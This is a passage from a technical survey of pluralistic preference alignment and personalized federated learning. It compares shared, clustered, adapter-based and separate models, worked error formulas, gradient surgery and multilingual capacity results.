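The US result may overstate how well the method handles new groups. The groups are defined by attributes such as income, ideology, race and sex, so the same respondents can belong to both a training group and a test group. Countries don't overlap like this, and the gain there was at least as large. Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys. The predictor was given 12 of a person's answers and predicted 18 others, and it beat the alternatives on all 15 topics. Predicting individual answers matters because a group's average can hide members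 who disagree with it.

All of these tests used multiple-choice questions in English. Choosing an option in a survey is much simpler than judging a long reply, and correctly predicting a group's opinion doesn't show which replies its members would want from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues warn that the method would also reproduce a group's harmful preferences as readily as its harmless ones.

*PluralLLM* trains the same predictor by federated learning. Each country is a client that trains the predictor on its own respondents' answers to Pew's international surveys, and the server averages the results with FedAvg. The embeddings come from Alpaca-7B. The paper uses 60% of the countries for training and the other 40% to test how well the predictor adapts to new countries.

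The federated predictor scored about 4% higher on the new countries than one trained centrally. *PluralLLM* also reports that the federated predictor converged 46% faster, because it took 634 rounds while central training took 1,180 passes. But each round included six local passes, so each client made about 3,800 passes in all, and federated training did not take less computation.

*PluralLLM* also reports a fairness index close to 1, about the same as with central training. The index is 1 / (1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the countries' scores divided by their mean. If the scores typically differ from the mean by 10%, the index is still 0.99, so a value near 1 rules out only large gaps between countries.

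### Inferring a vector for each user

Group preference optimization requires answers labeled by group. The method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the data show which comparisons came from the same person. An encoder takes a few of that person's comparisons and produces a vector z, a list of numbers meant to capture the person's tastes. A shared reward model, r(x, y, z), then scores each answer with z as an extra input.

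The encoder outputs a probability distribution q over possible vectors, which is wide when the comparisons leave the person's tastes uncertain. Training the encoder and the reward model together maximizes

E[log P(chosen over rejected | z)] − b · KL(q ‖ N(0, I)).

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. The second, weighted by b, keeps q near a standard normal distribution, so that z carries information about the person only where it improves the predictions. This b is unrelated to the β in policy training.

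To train a policy on these rewards, Poddar and colleagues had to put them on a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. They replaced each person's rewards with Borda counts based on that person's predicted choices alone. They then trained policies that take z as an input, so one policy can treat different people differently. They did this only for simulated robots and navigation tasks, where choosing the most informative comparisons halved the number of questions a new user had to answer.

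For language, they tested only the reward models, using simulated users who each cared about one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. GPT-4's ratings of the answers determined which answer each user preferred. Kim and Kim (2026) later repeated the test on newer models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

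| Test | Model | User types | Single reward model | Variational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 2 | 49.84 | 74.75 |
| Poddar and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 2 | 47.17 | 76.41 |
| Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 4 | 53.48 | 61.49 |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | 62.25 | 62.37 |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 62.59 | 62.66 |
| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 57.07 | 57.03 |
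| Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 57.40 | 57.14 |

The gains of up to 29 points disappeared in the later tests. With four types of user, the encoder gave everyone almost the same vector, a failure known as posterior collapse. The method was then in effect a single reward model, with all the problems of the first view. With two types, the vectors still varied between users but hardly improved the predictions.

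The choice of data may explain much of the difference. Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so a single reward model could do little better than guess. Kim and Kim describe no such filter, and their single reward model was right 62% of the time with two types. When many comparisons can be predicted without knowing who made them, learning to use z helps less. Kim and Kim add that a powerful reward model can predict most choices from the text alone. In a simple test about favourite pets, the variational method reached 99.67% on the 3-billion-parameter model but only 75.33% on the 8-billion one. If collapse does get worse as models grow, good results on small models are weak evidence that the method will work on large ones.

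Kim and Kim prevent the collapse by inventing a second user for each real one, who makes the opposite choice every time. They train the encoder to give the two users vectors that point in opposite directions, which is impossible unless the vectors depend on their choices. With four types of user, accuracy rose to 61.56% on the smaller model and 62.21% on the larger one, about 5 points above the single reward model. With two types, it rose by only about a point.

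Federated training adds to the problem because each client has few comparisons. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the standard bell-shaped distribution with a mixture learned from all the clients, so that a client with little data can fall back on patterns common in the population. It also adds a loss that keeps the typical kinds of preference distinct. The method beat a single reward model on a dataset of conflicting comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness.

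### Adapters on a shared model

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 parameters, while a rank-8 LoRA adapter for it has 12,288, about 2% as many. A developer could keep one full language model and store a separate adapter for each group.

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), each client trains the shared model and its own adapter at the same time. As in FedRep, the client returns only the shared part to the server. Unlike SharedRep-RLHF, this method changes the policy as well as the rewards, so two clients can get opposite answers to the same prompt.

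The theorem concerns how much the clients' gradients conflict in direction, which limits how well federated training can converge. If each adapter learns what is specific to its client, the shared model's gradients conflict less, but there is extra error until the adapters finish training. Larger adapters can learn more but take longer to train, so a middle size may be best. In the experiment, rank 4 gave the highest accuracy and rank 16 the lowest, though the differences were small.

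The experiment provides little evidence about whether clients were better served. Jiang and Sarkar used DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, and five clients with 120 comparisons each from a Stanford dataset of human preferences. The version with adapters ended with smaller gradients than ordinary federated training, a sign that training had settled further. But its accuracy was similar, at about 80%, and they measured it on the same comparisons that the clients had trained on.

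A larger experiment gives better evidence for sharing. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, trained LoRA adapters for a reward model based on Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters. They simulated 40 clients in four equal groups. Each group preferred either elementary or PhD-level answers, and either humorous or serious ones. The clients fine-tuned one of three starting models on their own comparisons, with the following accuracy in percent:

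| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on pooled data | 50.45 | 52.15 |
| A separate model for each true group | 92.20 | 91.45 |
| One federated model | 50.40 | 93.45 |

Before fine-tuning, the federated model did no better than chance, but after ten steps it outperformed models trained separately for each group. Kim and colleagues argue that, as in the formality example for FedRep, clients with opposite preferences still help the model learn the same distinctions. Their opposite preferences cancel out when the server averages the updates, so the resulting model has no strong preference, and a few local steps can train it toward either one.

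The pooled model did badly because the conflict occurred within every batch of its training data, which made it confident in its verdicts, including the wrong ones. Ten steps corrected only 21% of its errors, compared with 92% of the federated model's.

The cancellation works only if the groups are balanced. When the two groups that preferred elementary answers had 15 clients each and the other two had 5 each, the shared model leaned toward the majority, so minority clients had to adapt it much more. Kim and colleagues propose discovering the groups during training and sampling clients from them evenly. The second view also gives badly served groups extra weight, but there the shared model is the final product. Here each client adapts the shared model before using it, and sampling evenly only keeps it neutral enough for every client to do so.

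These clients were easier to serve than most real minorities would be. Each had about 1,200 comparisons for training, and GPT-4o-mini had written the answers to differ in exactly the styles that the groups cared about. Real annotators are less consistent, and nobody knows in advance which groups they form. Kim and colleagues also assembled a dataset of 144,502 comparisons of Reddit summaries, in which each client is one of 34 real annotators. The annotators made an average of 4,250 comparisons each, so even this dataset doesn't test how well an adapter would serve a group that has supplied only twenty comparisons.

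## Fourth view: separate models once groups differ enough

Every design in the third view keeps a shared part that all the groups influence. Supporters of the fourth view accept sharing among similar groups but argue that a group whose preferences differ greatly from the others' should train its own model. Then nobody has to put the groups' scores on a common scale or decide how much weight each group deserves. A group that exaggerates its complaints harms only its own model. More data also keeps improving a separate model, while a model shared by groups with different needs keeps some error no matter how much data they supply.

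The drawback is that each model is trained on data from fewer people. Whether separate models work better than a shared one therefore depends on how much the groups' preferences differ and how much data each group has.

### A threshold for separation

Chen and colleagues consider m clients with N samples in all. They measure each client's excess error, which is how much worse its model performs than the best possible model for that client. Leaving out constants, they prove these guarantees for the average client:

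- FedAvg: 1/N + R²
- Local training: m/N

As before, R² measures how far the clients' best models lie from a common centre. The term 1/N is the sampling error of a model trained on all clients' data. Under local training, each client has only about N/m samples, so its sampling error is m times as large, but differences between clients add no error.

FedAvg has the better guarantee when R² is below roughly m/N, and local training has the better one when R² is above it. Chen and colleagues also prove that no method, including personalized ones, can get its worst-case error below 1/N plus the smaller of R² and m/N, apart from constant factors. One of the two simplest methods, FedAvg or local training, therefore always reaches this limit.

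Take 100 groups with 1,000 samples each. N is 100,000, so the threshold is of order 100/100,000 = 0.001. With all constants set to 1, the errors are:

| R² | FedAvg | Local training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.01001 | 0.001 |

More data lowers the threshold. With 10,000 samples per group, it falls to 0.0001. Groups with an R² of 0.0005 would then do better with separate models, although they gained from sharing one when they had less data.

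A developer can't observe R² directly, because it depends on the models the groups would have with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues suggest training both a shared model and separate ones, then keeping whichever approach has the lower test error. With preference data, this requires setting aside some comparisons from every group for testing.

### What the theorem leaves out

Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that these two methods are enough in practice, because constant factors matter. In the earlier example of Ditto's penalty, the best compromise between the local and global models halved the error of a client with 10 samples, which is the most any client in that example can gain over the better of the two. Under the theorem, a halving is no improvement because it is only a constant factor. In the version published two years later, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated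 Learning* (2023), Chen and colleagues call their result an "approximate alternative". They add that FedAvg followed by local fine-tuning is also optimal in this sense, under further conditions. The theorem is an argument against a single shared model for distant groups, but it doesn't show that separate models beat personalized ones.

The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward in every direction like a bowl and has one lowest point. Some regression problems meet this condition, but training a neural network doesn't. The 0.001 figure is a distance between parameters, so a developer can't use it to judge how much two groups may disagree before they should have separate language models.

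FedAvg can have the lower average error even when one group would do much better training alone. Suppose 99 of the 100 groups have the same best model, and the last group's best model is at a squared distance of 0.05 from it. R² is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005, which is below the threshold, so FedAvg has the lower average error. But the last group's error under FedAvg is about 0.049, which is 49 times its error when trained alone. The best arrangement is for the 99 groups to share a model and the last group to train separately.

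The limit for all methods assumes that groups have similar amounts of data, which is false when one group has far less than the others. The guarantees for FedAvg and local training still hold for each group if R² is the largest squared distance of any group from the centre. A group with nᵢ samples has a local error of order 1/nᵢ, so it should train alone only when R² is larger than that. At R² = 0.01, a group with 1,000 samples should train alone because its local error would be about 0.001. A group with 20 samples should share a model because its local error would be about 0.05, but if all the large groups train alone, it has no one to share with.

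### Three players and one estimate

Donahue and Kleinberg calculate exact errors for their hospital problem, in which each player estimates one number. Player i has nᵢ samples, each with noise variance σ², and the true values have variance τ² across players. Players who share a model average their own estimates, weighting each by that player's share of their combined samples, nᵢ/N.

The error of the shared estimate has two parts. The first is noise. Player i's estimate has variance σ²/nᵢ and weight nᵢ/N, so it contributes (nᵢ/N)² · σ²/nᵢ = nᵢσ²/N², and these contributions add up to σ²/N. The second comes from differences between players. Each other player's true value enters with weight nᵢ/N, while player j's own value gets (N − n_j)/N less weight than player j would want. Squaring these weights and multiplying by τ² gives

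error for j = σ²/N + τ² · [Σ nᵢ² + (N − n_j)²] / N²,

where the sum runs over the other players.

Let σ² = 10 and τ² = 1. With 5 samples each, three players who share a model have a noise term of 10/15 = 0.67 and a difference term of (25 + 25 + 100)/225 = 0.67. Their total error is 1.33, compared with 10/5 = 2 for a player alone. With 25 samples each, the noise term falls to 0.13 but the difference term stays at 0.67, which gives the error of 0.8 from the earlier example, twice what a player would get alone.

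For M players with n samples each, the formula simplifies to

(1/M) · σ²/n + (1 − 1/M) · τ²,

a weighted average of the local error and the variance between players. Sharing helps if σ²/n is greater than τ², which here means fewer than 10 samples each. This matches the threshold of Chen and colleagues, where clients should separate once their differences exceed the sampling error of one client.

Players of unequal size may disagree about whom to join. In the earlier case of 5, 5 and 25 samples, the errors under each arrangement are:

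| Who shares a model | First small player | Second small player | Large player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| The two small players | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| The second small player and the large one | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

The small players do best as a pair. In a model shared by all three, the large player has 25/35, or 71%, of the weight, so the small players get an estimate that mostly describes the large one. The large player would do best with exactly one small partner, but that partner would do better with the other small player, so the only stable arrangement is the small pair with the large player alone. Small groups may therefore gain by pooling their data with each other and leaving out the majority, even when they are no more alike than any other two groups.

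These are expected errors for players who know how much data they have but not how unusual they are. Suppose three players have 5 samples each, two of them have the same true value, and the third's value is 3 away. The formula for a typical player predicts a lower error from sharing, but the third player's error would be 0.67 + 4 = 4.67 if it shared and 2 if it didn't.

### Flexible weights restore the case for joining

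So far, everyone who shares has had to use the same estimate. Donahue and Kleinberg next let each player mix the shared estimate with its own, as in APFL. When three players have 25 samples each, the best mixture takes 71% from a player's own estimate and 29% from the shared one. Its error is 0.32, compared with 0.4 from training alone. They prove that in this model, a player can always lower its error by giving the shared estimate some weight.

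Small players may still prefer to leave out a large one. In one example, three players have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. A small player's error is 0.280 if all four share and 0.278 if only the three small ones do. The preference disappears when players can weight every other player's estimate separately, because they can give an unhelpful player a weight of zero. The small players' error then falls to 0.269.

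The gain is larger in the example with 5, 5 and 25 samples. Under Donahue and Kleinberg's formula for the best weights, a small player gives a weight of 0.494 to its own estimate, 0.161 to the other small player's and 0.345 to the large player's. Its error falls to 0.99, far below the 1.5 it gets by pairing with the other small player. The large player's error also falls, to 0.34. But the players must know both variances to set these weights.

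Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Optimal Model Averaging* (2021), with few assumptions about how the data arise. When clients estimate a mean, some averaging with the global model always reduces the expected error of a noisy local model, but the reduction can be tiny. If the local model has variance v and the global model has no noise and lies at a squared distance D² from the client's true mean, the best average removes a fraction v/(v + D²) of the local model's expected error. If D² is 99 times v, the reduction is 1%. A developer could reasonably ignore such a small gain and train the distant group separately.

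### Letting clients sort themselves

A developer can also train a few models and have similar clients share each one, but nobody knows beforehand which clients are similar. Ghosh, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning*, proposed the iterative federated clustering algorithm (IFCA), which finds the clusters during training. The developer chooses the number of models, k, and gives each one different starting parameters. One round runs as follows:

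1. The server sends all k models to the sampled clients.
2. Each client calculates every model's loss on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
3. It trains that model for a few steps and returns the result, along with the model's number.
4. The server averages the returned versions of each model separately.

Ghosh and colleagues tested IFCA on rotated images of digits and rotated CIFAR-10 photographs. All of a client's images had the same rotation, one of four for the digits and one of two for the photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

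| Data | Images per client | IFCA | Global model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | 94.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Digits | 200 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 80.1 |
| Photographs | 500 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 34.0 |

In this test, complete separation was far worse than one shared model, and separation into the right clusters was better than both. The conditions were favourable because the clusters were equally large and designed to differ sharply. IFCA also had a small advantage, because clients chose among its models by loss on the labelled test images. Ghosh and colleagues report that in another team's test, on handwriting from real users, a similar algorithm beat the global model but lost to several other methods. They suggest that the handwriting may not form clear clusters.

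Their theory also favours large clusters. For linear regression with d parameters, m clients and n samples per client, the main term of the error bound is of order

(σ/p) · √(d/(mn)),

where p is the share of clients in the smallest cluster. If somebody had revealed the clusters in advance, the smallest one could achieve about σ · √(d/(pmn)). The bound is worse by a factor of 1/√p, which is 1.4 for a cluster with half the clients and 10 for one with 1%. For more general convex losses, the main term grows with 1/p to the power 2.5, so halving the smallest cluster makes it almost six times as large. These are upper bounds, and actual errors may be smaller.

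The proofs also assume that each model starts close to its own cluster's optimum. For linear regression, it must start within a quarter of the smallest distance between any two clusters' optima. In simulations, Ghosh and colleagues instead tried ten random starts per trial and counted the trial as successful if any of them worked. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) groups clients using a matrix of their similarities before starting the IFCA rounds.

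Choosing the wrong number of clusters can undo the benefit. *Your Data, My Model* (2024) compared IFCA with a method that doesn't need to know the number in advance. The two performed about equally when IFCA had the correct number, but IFCA did much worse when the researchers set it to find two clusters in data that had five. A developer who expects only two kinds of preference could lose the less common kinds in the same way.

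### Sorting annotators by their choices

The first stage of MaxMin-RLHF works like IFCA, with annotators as clients and reward models as the models they choose among. Chakraborty and colleagues describe it as expectation-maximization, which here alternates between estimating each annotator's group and fitting a reward model to each group. Their version assigns each annotator to exactly one group.

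Placing a person correctly takes more than a handful of comparisons. Recall the groups that choose A 70% and 20% of the time, and suppose that every comparison divides them this way and that the reward models are already correct. The algorithm then places a person in the second group if A makes up less than 44% of that person's choices. The chance of a mistake depends on the number of comparisons:

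| Comparisons per person | First group misplaced | Second group misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Even a low error rate can fill much of a small cluster with misplaced people. Suppose 1,000 people each make 10 comparisons, with 950 people in the majority and 50 in the minority. The algorithm places about 45 people from the majority in the minority's cluster, along with 48 of the minority's members. Nearly half of the data for the minority's reward model then comes from the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues placed everyone correctly, but their two groups were the same size.

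Taking group sizes into account helps only partly. If the algorithm also used the fact that 95% of people belong to the majority, it would misplace only about 10 majority members, but it would put 6 of the 50 minority members in the majority's cluster. Soft clustering avoids having to place each person entirely in one cluster. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* (2022) describes a successor to IFCA in which each piece of a client's data can belong to different clusters with different probabilities. This would suit a person who agrees with one group about politics and another about manners.

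### FedBiscuit: several judges, one language model

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies clustering to preferences that stay on users' devices. Its basic method, FedBis, replaces the reward model with a binary selector, a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The devices train the selector with FedAvg. The server then uses the selector to label pairs of answers from the main language model, and fine-tunes that model on the labels with Direct Preference Optimization.

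FedBiscuit trains three or five selectors. After a warm-up, each client periodically measures every selector's loss on held-out comparisons and joins the one with the lowest loss. The server then moves clients from crowded selectors to their next choices until cluster sizes differ by at most one. Wu and colleagues do this because a selector with few clients may overfit. The server labels each pair of answers by a majority vote of the selectors.

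This procedure gives a minority little protection. With three equal clusters, a minority of 10% can fill at most 30% of one cluster, so other people's preferences dominate every selector. Even if a group filled a whole cluster, its selector would be outvoted two to one whenever the other two disagreed with it. FedBiscuit trains separate selectors but still trains only one policy, based on their majority choice. Another reason Wu and colleagues used several selectors was to make it harder for the language model to exploit any one selector's mistakes.

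The results are mixed. The summary task's score is how often another model chose the summary over a human-written one. The question task's score is how often GPT-4-turbo chose the answer over GPT-4's, corrected for length. FedBiscuit used three selectors in every row below.

| Task and language model | Selector | Before preference training | FedBis | FedBiscuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Gemma-2B | Qwen-2-0.5B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 78.5% |
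| Summaries, Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B | 67.3% | 77.3% | 83.8% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B | 76.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% |
| Questions, Gemma-2B | Gemma-2B | 2.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2B | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the weak results on summaries to the annotators having met regularly to agree on standards. The question data are not much better for testing conflicting values, because the preferred answer was the one with more likes on Reddit and the 200 simulated clients differed in which topics they covered. The scores also measure general quality, so they don't show whether the answers matched any cluster's preferences.

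### FedFew: three models for everyone

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning*, combine a small set of models with priority for badly served clients. Their method, FedFew, looks for K models that minimize

max over clients i of [min over models k of Lᵢ(θₖ)],

where Lᵢ(θₖ) is the loss of client i under model k. Each client counts only its best model, and training concentrates on the client whose best model is worst.

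IFCA also gives each client its best model, but a client's choice can jump from one round to the next. FedFew smooths the choice. Client i trains all K models, and the server gives its update to model k a weight of

exp(−Lᵢ(θₖ)/μ) / Σⱼ exp(−Lᵢ(θⱼ)/μ).

With μ = 0.1 and losses of 0.5 and 0.6, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A smaller μ brings the method closer to IFCA's hard choice of a single model. A second set of weights favours clients that none of the models serves well.

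That priority is weaker than it looks for a statistical minority, because Guo and colleagues' implementation first multiplies each client's loss by that client's share of the data. A client with 5% of the data therefore needs four times the loss of a client with 20% to count as equally badly served.

The theorem bounds the average excess error by

[(m − K)/m] · Δ + a term of order √(Kd/n),

where m is the number of clients, n their average number of samples, d the complexity of a model, and Δ the largest extra loss that any client would suffer from using another client's best model. With 20 clients, moving from one model to three lowers the first term only from 0.95Δ to 0.85Δ. The proof treats clients in the same cluster as if they might be as different as any two clients, so the bound says little about how well three models can serve clients that form three tight clusters. The second term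 grows with K, because more models have to be learned from the same data.

FedFew with three models had the best or joint-best accuracy in seven of nine benchmark settings and came second in the other two. Its largest lead was on CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, where it reached 53.7% and the next best method, APFL, reached 46.7%. Two medical datasets also allow a comparison with clients training alone. Each table cell gives the average accuracy across clients, followed by the lowest accuracy of any client.

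| Method | Digestive-tract images, 5 clients | Skin images, 6 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 92.2 / 80.5 | 65.4 / 41.1 |
| FedAvg | 86.0 / 82.2 | 64.7 / 48.5 |
| Ditto | 92.4 / 80.7 | 69.5 / 52.2 |
| IFCA | 82.1 / 40.2 | 53.6 / 23.2 |
| FedFew | 92.8 / 83.9 | 69.6 / 55.4 |

On average, local training beat FedAvg on both datasets, by 6 points on the first. But the worst-served client did better under FedAvg on both datasets, by 7 points on the skin images, which came from real medical centres. A developer who looked only at averages would train a separate model for each client and leave the worst-served one with a less accurate model.

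IFCA did worst by far, although it also had three models. With only five or six clients, some of its clusters must contain just one or two clients, so putting a client in the wrong cluster may do a lot of harm. FedFew's lead on these data is small, and three models for six clients barely tests whether a few models can serve many clients.

The extra models' contribution is also uncertain. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of models from 1 to 10 on CIFAR-10, a single model scored highest, at 91.3%, while FedAvg, which also trains one model, scored about 61%. They suggest that the clients' images are similar enough for one good model and that larger sets of models converge more slowly. Neither reason explains the 30-point gap between the two single models. If the clients' own training steps affected the scores, part of FedFew's success may come from personalization rather than multiple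 models.

### What separation costs

The main objection to the fourth view is that small groups need other people's data most. In the digit experiment, a client with 50 images reached only 63% when trained alone. The problem is smaller for language models, because each group's model starts from the same pretrained network, which already encodes grammar and facts, and has to learn only preferences from the group's own data. Even FedBiscuit's selectors share one base model and differ only in their adapters. A group can still have too little data to learn preferences alone. In the tests of Group Preference Optimization, separate reward models overfitted when trained on 15 or 20 examples.

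With adapters, separate models also need little storage, but adapters don't reduce the work of checking them, which was one argument for a single model. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 replies to some kind of prompt. A tester needs about 3,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. Three models require 9,000 replies and sixty require 180,000, and the tester has to repeat the work after every update. The tester can reuse the prompts but still has to judge each model's replies. If the budget for testing is fixed, adding models makes the check of each one less thorough, and a developer who allocates tests by number of users will check the smallest groups' models least.

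## Is the harm interference or contradiction?

Supporters of the four views disagree first about why sharing a model hurts some groups. One possible cause is interference, where the groups want compatible things but the model is too small to learn them all, or training for one group undoes what the model learned for another. A larger or better-trained single model may fix this. The other possible cause is contradiction, where two groups want different answers to the same input, so no single answer satisfies both, however large the model is.

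### Measuring negative transfer

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, define negative transfer by the condition

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where A is the training algorithm, T the group's own data, S everyone else's data, and R the expected error on the group's own task. The left side is the group's error after training on both datasets, and the right side is its error after training on its own data alone. The difference between them is the negative transfer gap.

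Both sides of the comparison use the same algorithm. If a developer instead compared the shared model with the best known method for training on the group's own data, a poor algorithm could be mistaken for harmful data. The gap also depends on how much data the group has. In Donahue and Kleinberg's hospital problem, sharing helped three players when they had 5 samples each but hurt them when they had 25 each, even though the differences between them were the same in both cases.

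*FL-GUARD* (Lin, Shou and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to federated learning. A client's gain is the shared model's accuracy on the client's data minus the local model's accuracy. During training, each client estimates its gain, and the server takes the median over clients and averages it over recent rounds. If the result is negative in too many rounds, the clients start training personalized models. The median prevents a few dishonest clients from distorting the result, but it also hides a minority's losses. If 60% of clients gain and 40% lose, the median is positive, so personalized training does not start.

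The gap doesn't show what causes the harm. Wang and colleagues trace negative transfer to differences between the groups' joint distributions of inputs and answers. The distributions can differ because one group asks about farming and the other about law, in which case a large enough model can learn both subjects. They can also differ because the groups want different answers to the same question. A small model could produce the same gap in either case.

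### When gradients conflict

Training lowers a loss by moving the parameters against its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. When two groups share a model, the parameters move against the sum of the two groups' gradients. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if their inner product is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees.

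Take a model with two parameters, and let the groups' gradients be g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −3. After a small step of size η against the sum, the first group's loss falls by about

η · (‖g₁‖² + g₁·g₂) = η · (9 − 3) = 6η.

The same formula for the second group gives η · (2 − 3) = −η, so its loss rises by η because the first group's longer gradient dominates the step.

Gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

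- g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) · g₂ = (3, 0) + 1.5 · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)
- g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) · g₁ = (−1, 1) + ⅓ · (3, 0) = (0, 1)

The new sum is (1.5, 2.5). A step against it lowers the first group's loss by 4.5η and the second group's by η. If the gradients don't conflict, the method leaves them unchanged.

Yu and colleagues expect harm when gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss has high curvature. A step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than their gradients predict. They don't consider conflict alone harmful, because a step against the average gradient still lowers the average loss. In a set of simulated robot tasks, gradient surgery raised performance by more than 30 percentage points.

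The convergence theorem for gradient surgery shows where the method fails. For two convex losses, the method leads either to the lowest total loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, so the projection reduces both to zero and training stops.

Contradictory preferences produce exactly this situation. Suppose one group prefers answer A to answer B 80% of the time and another prefers it 20% of the time. If the reward model predicts A with probability p, the two groups' gradients are

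(p − 0.8) · v and (p − 0.2) · v,

where v is the gradient of A's lead over B in score. Both are multiples of the same vector. Whenever p lies between 0.2 and 0.8, they point in exactly opposite directions, whether the network has two parameters or a trillion. Surgery would then leave p wherever it happened to be. If p started at 0.95, both groups would want it lower, and training would stop at about 0.8, which is the first group's ideal. If it started at 0.05, training would stop at the second group's ideal.

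Yu and colleagues expect the randomness of training batches to prevent exact opposition in practice. Batches that mix many prompts would keep the parameters moving, but no change would help both groups on the contested prompt. Their own setup avoids contradiction because the model receives the task's identity as an input, so it can respond differently to the same image or situation.

### Plain weighted sums do almost as well

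Gradient surgery and similar methods need a separate gradient for every task, which slows training. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these methods with simply adding up the losses. The tests covered recognizing pairs of digits, recognizing 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities, and reinforcement learning. None of the methods consistently beat the plain sum once it was combined with ordinary protections against overfitting. The paper suggests that the methods had worked partly by reducing overfitting themselves.

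In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied French's share of the training examples from 10% to 90% and plotted the losses on the two languages. The best results form a curve called the Pareto front, on which neither loss can fall without the other rising. Gradient surgery and four other methods all produced results on the same curve as weighted sums of the two losses. In most runs, the effective weights these methods gave each language hardly changed during training.

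Poor tuning may explain some of the earlier successes. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed. A new method could therefore seem better only because the learning rates tried for the competing methods happened to suit them poorly.

Using a larger model helped, although the special methods hadn't. Computing separate gradients slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. Xin and colleagues instead used that time to train a network four times as deep, with 187 million parameters rather than 120 million. The larger model did better for every weighting of French and Chinese, as one would expect if the two languages had been competing for capacity.

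Later theory gives special methods a narrower role. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyzes linear networks in which all tasks share a layer and each has its own head. If the shared layer has at least as many features as there are tasks, every task reaches its own optimum at once, whatever the weights. With fewer features, the tasks compete. In an example with three tasks and one shared feature, no set of weights reaches the most balanced trade-off. The paper also reports that special methods could reach balanced solutions that weighted sums missed on a real dataset. Such methods may therefore help protect the worst-served group when the model is too small.

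Researchers have continued to develop both approaches. *AutoScale* (2025) uses measures of gradient conflict and dominance to choose the weights for a plain sum. *CORD* (2026) trains language-model agents on two signals, rewards from the environment and imitation of a teacher, and projects one gradient so that it doesn't work against the other. The developer chooses which signal to protect. If the signals came from two groups of people, the developer would be choosing whose preferences have priority.

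### What languages show about capacity

The best measurements of interference come from multilingual training. Languages suit this purpose because French and Chinese sentences are different inputs, so a model can learn both without contradiction.

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages and tested them on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, because the model could apply what it had learned from related languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell for all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. Conneau and colleagues call this the curse of multilinguality.

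They then widened the network as they added languages. A wider model for 30 languages matched the original one for 7, but a still wider model for 100 did worse. They attribute this to the vocabulary, because all the languages still had to share 150,000 word pieces. A model can therefore have a wide enough network and still have too small a vocabulary.

Conneau and colleagues also had to decide how often to sample each language. Sampling English and French more often improved performance in those languages but worsened it in Swahili and Urdu, and the reverse. They raised each language's share of the data to the power 0.3, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another appeared only about 8 times as often. Developers face the same tradeoff with groups of unequal size, but for languages a larger model reduces it.

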